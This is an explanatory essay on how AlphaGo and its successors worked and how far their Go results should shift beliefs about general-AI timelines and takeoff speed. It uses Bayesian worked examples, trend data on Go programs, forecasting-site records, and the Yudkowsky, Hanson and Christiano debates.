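# How much a single game milestone should change beliefs about general AI

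## AlphaGo, and the two beliefs it was used to revise

AlphaGo is a computer program built by Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, to play the board game Go. Two players place stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional player on the full board without a head start, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. By the end of 2017 DeepMind had built a successor that learned without using any human games and beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0.

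Many people had expected it to take about another ten years for a Go program to beat a professional, and some of them wondered what else they had wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that AI could far surpass human ability in a very short time, and he counted the Go results as evidence for this view. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy and forecasting, thought the first win was impressive but much less sudden than it looked. Their disagreement is about general AI, meaning a system about as capable as people across nearly all the mental tasks an economy needs. AlphaGo was not such a system, and neither man claimed it was. How far a win at one game should change anyone's beliefs about general AI depends partly on what the program did.

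### Why search was not enough

Chess and Go are games of perfect information. Nothing is hidden, so a computer with unlimited time could follow every line of play to its end and pick the best move. The number of lines is roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the number of moves in a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, and b at about 250 and d at about 150 for Go. That is about 10^124 lines for chess and 10^360 for Go, too many for any computer to search in full.

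Chess programmers avoided this problem by cutting the search short. The program looks some moves ahead, stops, and scores the position it has reached with a formula that people wrote by hand. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played this way. Go was harder for computers partly because of the size of its tree and partly because nobody could write such a formula for it. A chess player can count the pieces and get a fair idea of who is ahead, but in Go the value of a stone depends on the stones around it and sometimes on stones across the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, no scientist ever found hand-written rules of thumb that worked for Go.

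The best Go programs before AlphaGo judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counting how often each side won, rather than by using a formula. Programmers call these playouts rollouts. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from the mid-2000s, runs more rollouts on moves that have done well so far and stores the results in a growing tree. This method brought programs to strong amateur level.

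### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind kept the tree search and added neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to produce the right outputs. The policy network suggests moves, and the value network evaluates positions.

The policy network takes the board as input and gives a probability for every legal move. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to favour the move the human player had made. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a cruder version for the rollouts, which was right 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds.

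A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. This self-play produced a network that beat the human-imitating one in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, the new network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

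The value network estimates who will win from a given position, a task for which nobody could write a formula. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised how those games had ended, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a single result. The team then trained it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game. A single estimate from the resulting network was nearly as accurate as rollouts that used the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

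To pick a move in a game, AlphaGo runs simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows the tree of lines the program has already considered, taking the move with the highest value of Q + u at every step. Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the move's probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move that a strong human might play therefore gets an early trial, and its bonus shrinks as results come in. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the program averages two estimates with equal weight, one from the value network and one from a single fast rollout to the end of the game. It then uses that average to update Q and N for each move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.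 This is safer than playing the move with the best average, because a move with only a few trials may have a high average by luck.

The policy network that imitated humans worked better inside this search than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people pick a varied handful of promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to settle on one.

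### The matches, and how to measure strength

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion. They played from 5 to 9 October 2015, and AlphaGo won all five formal games. It won only three of the five informal games, which allowed much less thinking time. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. The same day, *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go* (Science News, 2016) compared it with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov.

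An improved version of AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won 4–1. Commentators at first thought its Move 37 in the second game was a mistake, but it helped win the game. Lee won the fourth game with Move 78. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, each of these moves had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The best human players could no longer win a game against the program by January 2017, when a version known as Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

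The usual scale for comparing these versions is Elo. A player rated D points above an opponent has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) chance of winning, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 230-point lead means a 79% chance. Go players also have an older measure of strength, the number of extra stones the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. By custom, one stone makes up for one amateur rank. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with roughly 230 Elo points, so one stone also equals about 230 points.

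A rating lead converts only roughly into handicap stones. In DeepMind's tournament, some programs received a four-stone handicap, which amounted to three free moves under the tournament's rules. The handicap raised the rating of Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, from 1,929 to 2,526, or about 200 points per free move. For Pachi, each free move was worth only about 150 points.

### What AlphaGo Zero left out

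On 18 October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which dropped much of the machinery just described. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the program started from random play and learned without human games. The program's input was only the stones on the board and the recent history of the position, with no handcrafted features such as the number of stones a move would capture. One network replaced the earlier two, and the program no longer used rollouts.

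Some knowledge stayed in. The program had the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the grid, and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. It also kept the tree search, and the search is what makes the training work. The network plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. Because the search has looked ahead, the probabilities it arrives at (π) are usually better than the network's first guess (p). Training therefore pushes p towards π, and pushes the network's estimate of the winner (v) towards the actual winner (z), by minimising

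(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. A better network makes for a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round.

AlphaGo Zero overtook the Lee Sedol version after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72. It played on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while the older program had used 48. Training took far more chips than playing did. In those three days it played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 150 moves, that is over nine years of continuous play, so DeepMind must have run more than a thousand games at once.

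A larger version trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues rated it against its predecessors as follows.

| Version | Date | Result | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 60–0 against top professionals online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | October 2017 | 89–11 against Master | 5,185 |

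The last row is a fair check on the scale, because a lead of 327 points predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, and Zero won 89.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind applied one method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, training a separate network for each game. At chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, while examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. At Go, it was slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero, even though it did not use the game's symmetries.

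### Timelines and takeoff speed

People used these results to revise two beliefs about general AI, often without distinguishing them. One is about timelines, meaning when general AI will arrive. The other is about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability, or from a modest effect on the economy, to far beyond it. Someone could expect general AI in five years and think it will take decades to change the world, or expect it in 2100 and think the change will happen within a week.

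Evidence can also bear on when general AI will arrive but not on whether takeoff will be sudden. Suppose Go programs had gained one stone every year, but the experts had never plotted the trend and had guessed 2025 for the first win over a professional. They would then learn from the 2015 win that their guesses run late. If they had guessed the date of general AI in the same way, they should probably bring that forward too. They would have no new reason to expect a sudden takeoff, because the programs had improved steadily.

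*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) supports the opposite case with an observation from DeepMind's tests. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, which is the distance from amateur to professional. Brundage suggested that human players may occupy a fairly small band in the range of possible skill. If the same holds for other abilities, an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range could pass the top soon afterwards, which is a reason to expect a faster takeoff. This doesn't help predict when takeoff will begin, because the human range would be just as narrow in 2130 as in 2030.

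The takeoff question was already old when AlphaGo appeared. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated it with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves its own abilities very quickly and one project may leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky expected this to happen. Humans took over the planet with brains not so different from a chimpanzee's, and he saw this as a sign that improving the basic design of a mind can make an enormous difference. He thought a single team that found the right insights could leap ahead of everyone.

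Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a firm that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. His closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team building tools for building better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding, and the team broke up without having displaced anybody. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users accumulates over time. On that view, many firms share many small parts and none dominates. How far the best competitor can pull ahead depends on what Hanson called lumpy design, the degree to which quality depends on a few crucial choices. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom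 Debate*, Yudkowsky thought the Go results favored his side of this argument, though he granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the main defender of the gradual view, which in his version holds that slightly weaker AI will already have very large effects before very powerful AI arrives. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be very fast by ordinary standards, and it need not come late. Christiano's *Arguments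 about fast takeoff* treats the dispute as mostly about what happens before powerful general AI exists, and he expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then.

Other writers use the same words differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts lists alongside Christiano's, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A five-year takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. The division between the camps is not absolute either, since Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

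A Go match cannot directly test a claim about world output. It bears on takeoff speed only indirectly, as one example of how AI progress happens. It is evidence about whether one laboratory can get far ahead with a few ideas, as Yudkowsky expected, or whether a win like DeepMind's depends on accumulated components, hardware and effort.

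## How to calculate what one result should change

Even indirect evidence should change a belief by some amount, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how much. The person doing the calculation has to supply the inputs. Those in the examples below are illustrative, and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own and recalculate.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose there are only two views of how AI abilities improve. On the jumpy view, an ability fairly often gains a decade's worth of progress in one step. On the smooth view, this is rare. Someone who gives the jumpy view a 25% chance of being right holds odds of 1 to 3 on it. A new result changes those odds according to Bayes' rule:

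posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds after the result (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the jumpy view is true, divided by its probability if the smooth view is true. If the ratio is 3, prior odds of 1 to 3 for the jumpy view become 3 to 3, and belief in that view rises from 25% to 50%. If the ratio is 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 3, and the belief rises only to 33%.

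The likelihood ratio depends on what counts as the result. People in both camps could expect a computer to beat the best Go players eventually, so the win alone has a ratio of about 1 and should change nothing. Any evidence about takeoff comes from how early the win happened and how large a step it was.

The prior has to be a belief from before the event. Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff can't be the prior for AlphaGo, because he gave it after the Go matches and presumably took them into account. Multiplying it by a ratio for AlphaGo would count the same evidence twice.

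Jumpy progress and a fast takeoff are also different things. If a fast takeoff has a 60% chance when progress is jumpy and a 10% chance when it is smooth, someone who gives the jumpy view 25% should give a fast takeoff 22.5% (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10%). If a Go result then doubles their belief in the jumpy view to 50%, the chance of a fast takeoff rises to 35%, an increase of only about half.

### Why the absence of a jump must count

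A person who would raise their belief after a jump has to lower it when no jump comes. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a simple way to get these beliefs out of an expert. The interviewer asks how likely the event is, what the expert would believe if it happened, and what the expert would believe if it did not. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write down the condition that ties the answers together:

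p = q × p⁽¹⁾ + (1 − q) × p⁽⁰⁾

Here p is the present belief, q is the probability of the event, p⁽¹⁾ is the belief after the event happens, and p⁽⁰⁾ is the belief after it fails to happen. The average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the present belief.

Suppose a game has a 15% chance of a decade-sized jump if progress is jumpy and a 5% chance if it is smooth. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that progress is jumpy should expect a jump with probability 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 5%, which is 7.5%. If the jump comes, their credence in the jumpy view rises to 50%. If it doesn't, their credence falls to 23%. The fall is small because most games would show no jump on either view, but it happens 92.5% of the time, so over many games the small falls add up to as much as the rare large rises. Someone who updates on AlphaGo and ignores every game in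 which programs improved slowly will drift towards the jumpy view even if it is false.

Dai and colleagues use the same quantities to estimate how informative an event is likely to be. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of a belief held with probability x, −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when a person is certain. The value of information is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer is known. In the example, the present entropy is 0.81 bits and the average afterwards is 0.79, so watching this one game would remove about 2% of the uncertainty. The reduction is small despite the likelihood ratio of 3 because that ratio applies only if the milestone is reached, which is unlikely.

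Forecasters who did this exercise with real questions about AI also got small numbers. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight forecasters with strong records then estimated how much each outcome would change their forecasts. In a comparison with popular questions from forecasting platforms, the most informative event was one in which AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual. It scored 6.34% of the maximum value of information. A question on deep learning revenue scored 1.68%, and a platform question on machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. These scores come from only eight people and concern extinction, not timelines or takeoff speed. They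 also depend on how likely the forecasters think each event is, so mass deaths caused by AI could change their minds a great deal and still score low if they think such deaths are very unlikely.

### Choosing the milestone afterwards

The ratio of 3 assumes that someone picked the game before knowing how it would turn out, but people usually hear about a game because something remarkable happened in it. Suppose ten games or tests are under way, each with the same chance of a decade-sized jump (15% on one view, 5% on the other), and the outcomes are independent under each view. The table shows the probability of several findings on each view and how each finding changes a starting belief of 25%.

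| Finding | If progress is jumpy | If progress is smooth | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one test named in advance jumped | 15% | 5% | 3.0 | 50% |
| At least one of ten jumped | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 40% |
| Exactly one of ten jumped | 35% | 32% | 1.1 | 27% |
| None of ten jumped | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 10% |

Someone who has heard about one spectacular result and knows nothing about the other nine games knows only that at least one of ten jumped. The smooth view gives this a 40% chance, because ten tries at a 5% event often produce one. Someone who has looked up the other nine and found steady progress in all of them knows that exactly one of ten jumped. Each of those nine has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.89. Together they multiply to 0.37, which reduces the ratio of 3 from the game that jumped to about 1.1. If exactly two of the ten had jumped, the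 ratio would be 3.7, which is higher than the 3 from a single jump on a test named in advance.

In a written exchange on takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about how much past surprises supported either view. Christiano said he would not be surprised to see research pay back ten times its cost "in a given case that was selected for working well". He also said that anyone who claims that events proved them right must be able to say beforehand what they expect. Besides Go, Yudkowsky's list of jumps included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. Such a list could be strong evidence, depending on how many technologies he would have to go through to compile it, but he did not list the ones that improved smoothly.

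Go doesn't fit neatly in either the first or the second row. Yudkowsky says he had named above-trend play at Go in advance as a warning sign, which would move it towards the first. But a jump at poker or translation would also have been news, and somebody would probably have written about what it meant for general AI. The number ten is also a guess. With thirty tests, the chance of at least one jump is 99% if progress is jumpy and 79% if it is smooth, so the ratio falls to about 1.3.

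### How far a game should move a date

Timelines need a different formula, because the belief is about a date and not about which of two views is true. If a person's beliefs about the two dates roughly follow bell curves, the standard result from linear regression is:

shift in the expected AGI date = correlation × (spread of AGI dates / spread of Go dates) × how early Go fell

A spread here is a standard deviation, so the person thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true date is within one spread of their best guess. The correlation is a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the person could work out exactly when to expect general AI from the date of the Go win, and at 0, that date would not change their forecast for general AI.

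Suppose someone's spread is 20 years for general AI and 5 years for Go, and the Go win comes ten years, or two spreads, before their best guess. With a correlation of 0.1, they should expect general AI 0.2 spreads earlier, which is 4 years. With a correlation of 0.5, they should expect it one spread earlier, which is 20 years. If they had expected general AI in 2060, they should now expect it in 2056 or 2040, depending on the correlation, which nobody has measured.

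The correlation between the dates of a Go win and of general AI probably can't be measured directly, since general AI will arrive for the first time only once. It describes a person's beliefs about what the two dates have in common. Go and general AI might depend on the same methods and chips, in which case an early win shows that these are improving faster than the person thought. The person may also have relied on the same bad habits when guessing both dates. Saying that no game should ever affect timelines implies a correlation of zero, which is a strong claim when the same laboratories and techniques are involved in both.

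One commenter on *[Link] AlphaGo*, a discussion of the 2016 announcement, wrote that going from superhuman vision to superhuman Go suggested superhuman everything was getting near. The commenter argued that strong play needs both slow learning from huge amounts of data and fast reasoning from very little, and that AlphaGo had combined the two. Someone who accepts this argument should use a high correlation, while someone who thinks AlphaGo's search worked because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner should use a low one.

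The size of the change also depends on the spreads. If the person's spread for Go had been 10 years instead of 5, the same surprise would be one spread early instead of two, and a correlation of 0.5 would move the AGI date by 10 years instead of 20. A confident forecaster therefore moves further than a cautious one, which can be a mistake. On a bell curve, a win two or more spreads early should happen only about 2% of the time, so the forecaster has some reason to think the 5-year spread was too narrow. It might be better to widen the spread for general AI too, in both directions.

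The formula also applies when a milestone is late. With a correlation of 0.5 and the original spreads, a game that falls five years later than expected should move the estimated AGI date 10 years later. Even with a high correlation, most of the uncertainty remains. The update multiplies the spread by √(1 − correlation²), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 20 years to about 17.

Years without general AI are also evidence, and some timeline models rely almost entirely on them. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains one such model, which treats each year of AI research as a trial that might produce AGI. The model generalises Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. In its simplest version, if the first trial had probability f and n years have passed without success, next year's chance is 1 / (1/f + n). With f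 at 1 in 100 and 60 failed years, it is 1 in 160. A Go win doesn't count as a success in this model, so it could affect the estimate only by changing someone's view of f, which Epoch AI notes depends on a subjective choice of comparison cases.

### Christiano's bound

A rival explanation can limit the likelihood ratio. Christiano made this point about the gap between chimpanzee and human abilities, which Yudkowsky takes as evidence for a fast takeoff. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, and that abilities not under selection can change abruptly. Engineers will be trying to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to grow more steadily.

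Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, a person thinks this explanation has probability p if the smooth view is right. Suppose also that the explanation, if true, guarantees a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Then the smooth view gives the gap a probability of at least p. The jumpy view can give it a probability of at most 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the jumpy view is at most 1/p.

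If p is 0.5, the ratio can't exceed 2, so a belief of 25% can rise to 40% at most. If p is 0.1, the limit is 10, and the same belief could reach 77%. The limit is therefore useful only if the rival explanation was fairly plausible beforehand. If the explanation makes the gap only 50% likely, the limit doubles, because the minimum probability of the gap under the smooth view is halved.

Yudkowsky disputed the value of p, arguing that theories which explain away the few contradictory data points often have low prior probabilities. He also thought Christiano's explanation missed the point, because evolution did find a small change that made a mind far more general, so such changes exist for AI designers to find. The value of p is also hard to estimate in practice. Christiano needs the probability from before anyone knew about the gap, but nobody can remember not knowing about humans, and explanations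 made up to fit a fact tend to feel more likely than they would have beforehand.

The same bound applies to Go. Christiano thinks leaps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. If someone would have given that account a 40% chance on the smooth view, and the account guarantees the leap, then the leap was at least 40% likely on the smooth view. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 2.5, and a 25% belief in the competing view can't rise above about 45%.

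Long arguments weaken evidence in a related way. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's chimpanzee argument, pointed out that each further level of the dispute is less certain to concern the original claim. By the fourth level, there is little reason to update. If four steps must all hold for a fact to bear on takeoff, and each has a 70% chance, the fact has only a 24% chance of being relevant. A likelihood ratio of 3 then shrinks to about 1.5 (0.24 × 3 + 0.76 × 1), assuming that an irrelevant fact is equally likely on both views.

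### Three programs from one laboratory

Bayes' rule allows someone to multiply the ratios for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, but each ratio after the first has to compare how likely that system was on each view given that the earlier ones already existed. The three results are not independent, because the same company built all three systems with closely related methods, and each later one started from what the team had learned on the one before. If they were independent and each had a ratio of 3, together they would have a ratio of 27 and would raise a belief from 25% to 90%.

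By then both views made a stronger successor likely. If the chance was 60% on the jumpy view and 50% on the smooth view, the ratio is 1.2. If the chances were the same for AlphaZero, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 4.3, and belief in the jumpy view rises to 59% instead of 90%.

For timelines, a standard formula gives the number of independent observations that n equally informative results are worth, if each pair has correlation c:

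n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Three results with a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much evidence as 1.07 independent ones. The later programs may still matter a lot for other beliefs. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero used one method for chess, shogi and Go, so both are better evidence about how general the method was than about how often AI progress makes sudden jumps.

Replacing the invented numbers with real ones requires estimating how surprising the Go result was, how strongly skill at Go correlates with general ability, and what each camp predicted before the matches. The surprise is the easiest to check, because we can measure how fast Go programs were improving before AlphaGo.

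## How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades before AlphaGo. Grace (2013) gathered the evidence for this rate in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which came out almost two years before the match with Fan Hui. Grace was then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.

Some of the early evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000. The winning program played against trainee professionals in their early teens, who were about as strong as a 6-dan amateur. (Amateur dan ranks run from 1 to 7, and each is worth about one stone.) The program received extra stones as a handicap, and the number it needed to win fell by a little under one a year. Progress was uneven, as the lowest winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change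 over another three years. Ranks on the KGS server are more reliable, because programs play many different people there. Zen, one of the strongest programs, climbed close to one rank a year on KGS between 2009 and 2013.

Grace also estimated that doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and fewer towards the top. That is consistent with faster hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

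*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. It uses the European Go Federation's scale, on which one amateur rank, or stone, is 100 points instead of DeepMind's 230, so this figure also comes to a little under a stone a year. But the average includes AlphaGo and its successors, so Grace's is the better guide to what people could have expected in 2015.

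### The dates people gave

People who extrapolated the trend got different dates. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which Brundage notes was one year off. Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade.

If programs gained one stone a year, Bostrom's estimate of a decade implies that the champion was ten stones stronger than the programs of 2014. Yamashita's estimate of four years implies a gap of only four stones in 2011, though he may have assumed a faster rate because programs had been improving quickly since Monte Carlo tree search arrived. Human ranks don't show whose estimate was closer, because professional ranks differ much less in strength than amateur ranks. By DeepMind's ratings, the gap was about seven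 stones, between the two estimates. Lee Sedol was at about 3,500 by Brundage's reading and Crazy Stone was at 1,929, a difference of nearly 1,600 points. If programs had kept gaining a stone a year from late 2015, they would have caught Lee around 2022.

Other forecasts were informal. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that Go might take another ten years. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. At about the same time, people at a meeting of game AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. CTV News reported that the Go community had expected to wait a few generations, and that the vice-president of the Korean Baduk Association called the defeat of Fan Hui "truly shocking".

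Nobody had surveyed expert opinion properly, so whether "the experts" were wrong by ten years depends on which experts you mean. Brundage and others had disputed Coulom's pessimism on Twitter well before DeepMind announced the win. AlphaGo should have been very surprising to someone who agreed with Coulom but only mildly surprising to someone who agreed with Bowling.

### What the forecasting sites show

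Metaculus, a site that combines probability forecasts from the public, opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on 22 December 2015, a month before DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result. The combined forecast rose from roughly 20–30% before the announcement to about 90% when the question closed on 1 March, and 131 people took part. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) treats this forecast as a sign of how unexpected AlphaGo was.

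The crowd's score of −4.4 on the question supports the lower figure. When an event happens, Metaculus scores a forecast of probability p as 100 × (log₂ p + 1), averaged over the time the question was open, so a steady 50% scores 0. The crowd would have scored −4.4 if it had forecast about 27% until 27 January and 90% from then on.

A 27% chance of a win within one year is not very pessimistic. At 27% every year, a win would have been more likely than not within about two and a half years. Coulom's forecast of ten years, read the same way, implies a chance of about 7% a year. The Metaculus crowd was therefore much less surprised than Coulom, but its question was also easier, because a win over any professional would have counted.

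People also made separate forecasts for the match with Lee Sedol. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee might still win. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February and drew 571 forecasters. The day before the first game, they gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and Metaculus forecasters gave it 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable for weeks. The Good Judgment page now shows a final forecast of 98%, but the question stayed open until 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won two games.

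Yudkowsky remembered these forecasts differently. He said that superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, had given AlphaGo around a 20% chance against Lee, and that he hadn't disagreed with them at the time. One commenter pointed to the figures of 64% and 65%. Another suggested that if superforecasters had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, people should trust superforecasters slightly more and Yudkowsky slightly less. Yudkowsky replied that neither site is open only to superforecasters, and linked to a comment on Good Judgment Open as an example of the estimates he remembered. He granted that his memory might be false, but said this would surprise him because he had bet his own money on the match.

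Yudkowsky could be right about some superforecasters, but one example can't show what they thought as a group. On Metaculus, a fairly large share of people did choose 20%, but more than 80% of forecasters chose something higher. Another commenter defended him by saying that forecasters had still been surprised, but earlier, when the Fan Hui announcement moved Metaculus from about 20% to 90%. They were, but the 20% was for a win within one particular year, and a person can give that answer while expecting the win two years later.

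Once play began, forecasters overcorrected. With AlphaGo two games up, 73 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one. He won the fourth game. DeepMind later rated this version of AlphaGo at 3,739, about 240 points above Brundage's figure for Lee. A lead of that size gives an 80% chance of winning each game, so the most likely score over five games is 4–1, and Lee's chance of winning at least one of the last three was about 50%.

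### Christiano's estimate

A forecast shows how surprised people were, but they may have been surprised because they didn't know the trend. In a September 2021 chat with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, which the three later published, Christiano tried to measure how far AlphaGo was above the trend itself. He thought people's views should not depend so heavily on whether DeepMind could find an expert who had made a very bad forecast.

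Christiano first measured AlphaGo's lead in stones, using Grace's rate of one stone a year and putting the best programs of 2012 at amateur 4 or 5 dan. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger, which is close to the trend, and one of those stones came from running on more computers. He also thought this version was already within one or two stones of the best humans, so beating Lee did not require a large jump. AlphaGo then gained about 8 more stones by 2017, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend. Christiano attributed about 3 of these to computing power, which left roughly 6 years. He subtracted a little more because he thought DeepMind's rating method exaggerated the margin, and settled on 5 years ahead of the nearest competition.

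After Yudkowsky questioned measuring the gap in stones, Christiano redid the calculation in Elo points. The strongest AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. If the earlier rate was 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in 5 years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least 2 years for the hardware the program used during games, and something more for ratings inflated by self-play, which left 7 to 9 years. In a later edit he wrote that his best guess was probably 10 years, and he agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He added that he had also understated how much of the gap AlphaGo had to cross to reach Lee's level.

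DeepMind's published ratings support most of these figures. Christiano calls the program AlphaZero, but the graph he cites is for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, which is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929. The chart in DeepMind (2017) starts with Crazy Stone and shows the same gap. The AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, rated 3,144, was 5.3 stones stronger than Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo Zero was another 8.9 stones stronger.

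Two of Christiano's inputs are less certain. The first is the rate of progress. He used 200 points a year, but a stone a year is 230 on DeepMind's conversion. At 230, the 3,256 points are 14 years of progress instead of 16, and the lead falls from 11 years to 9. The second is the starting date. DeepMind tested Crazy Stone for its 2016 paper, so the version it used probably dates from around 2015. Christiano could start from 2012 because programs had already reached about this level by then, and Brundage also describes a slowdown in the years that followed. At 200 points a year, AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead of the long-run trend and about 14 years ahead of what other people's programs could do in 2015.

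### Ratings from self-play

Christiano deducts Elo points for self-play because a program that trains against its own earlier versions gets good at beating them in particular. It may beat them more often than it would beat unrelated opponents of the same strength, in which case an Elo rating calculated from those games will be too high.

AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee version of AlphaGo 100–0, and the ratings put the gap between the two programs at 1,446 points. The score doesn't rule out a much smaller gap, since a gap of only 800 points would still give AlphaGo Zero about a 37% chance of winning 100 games in a row.

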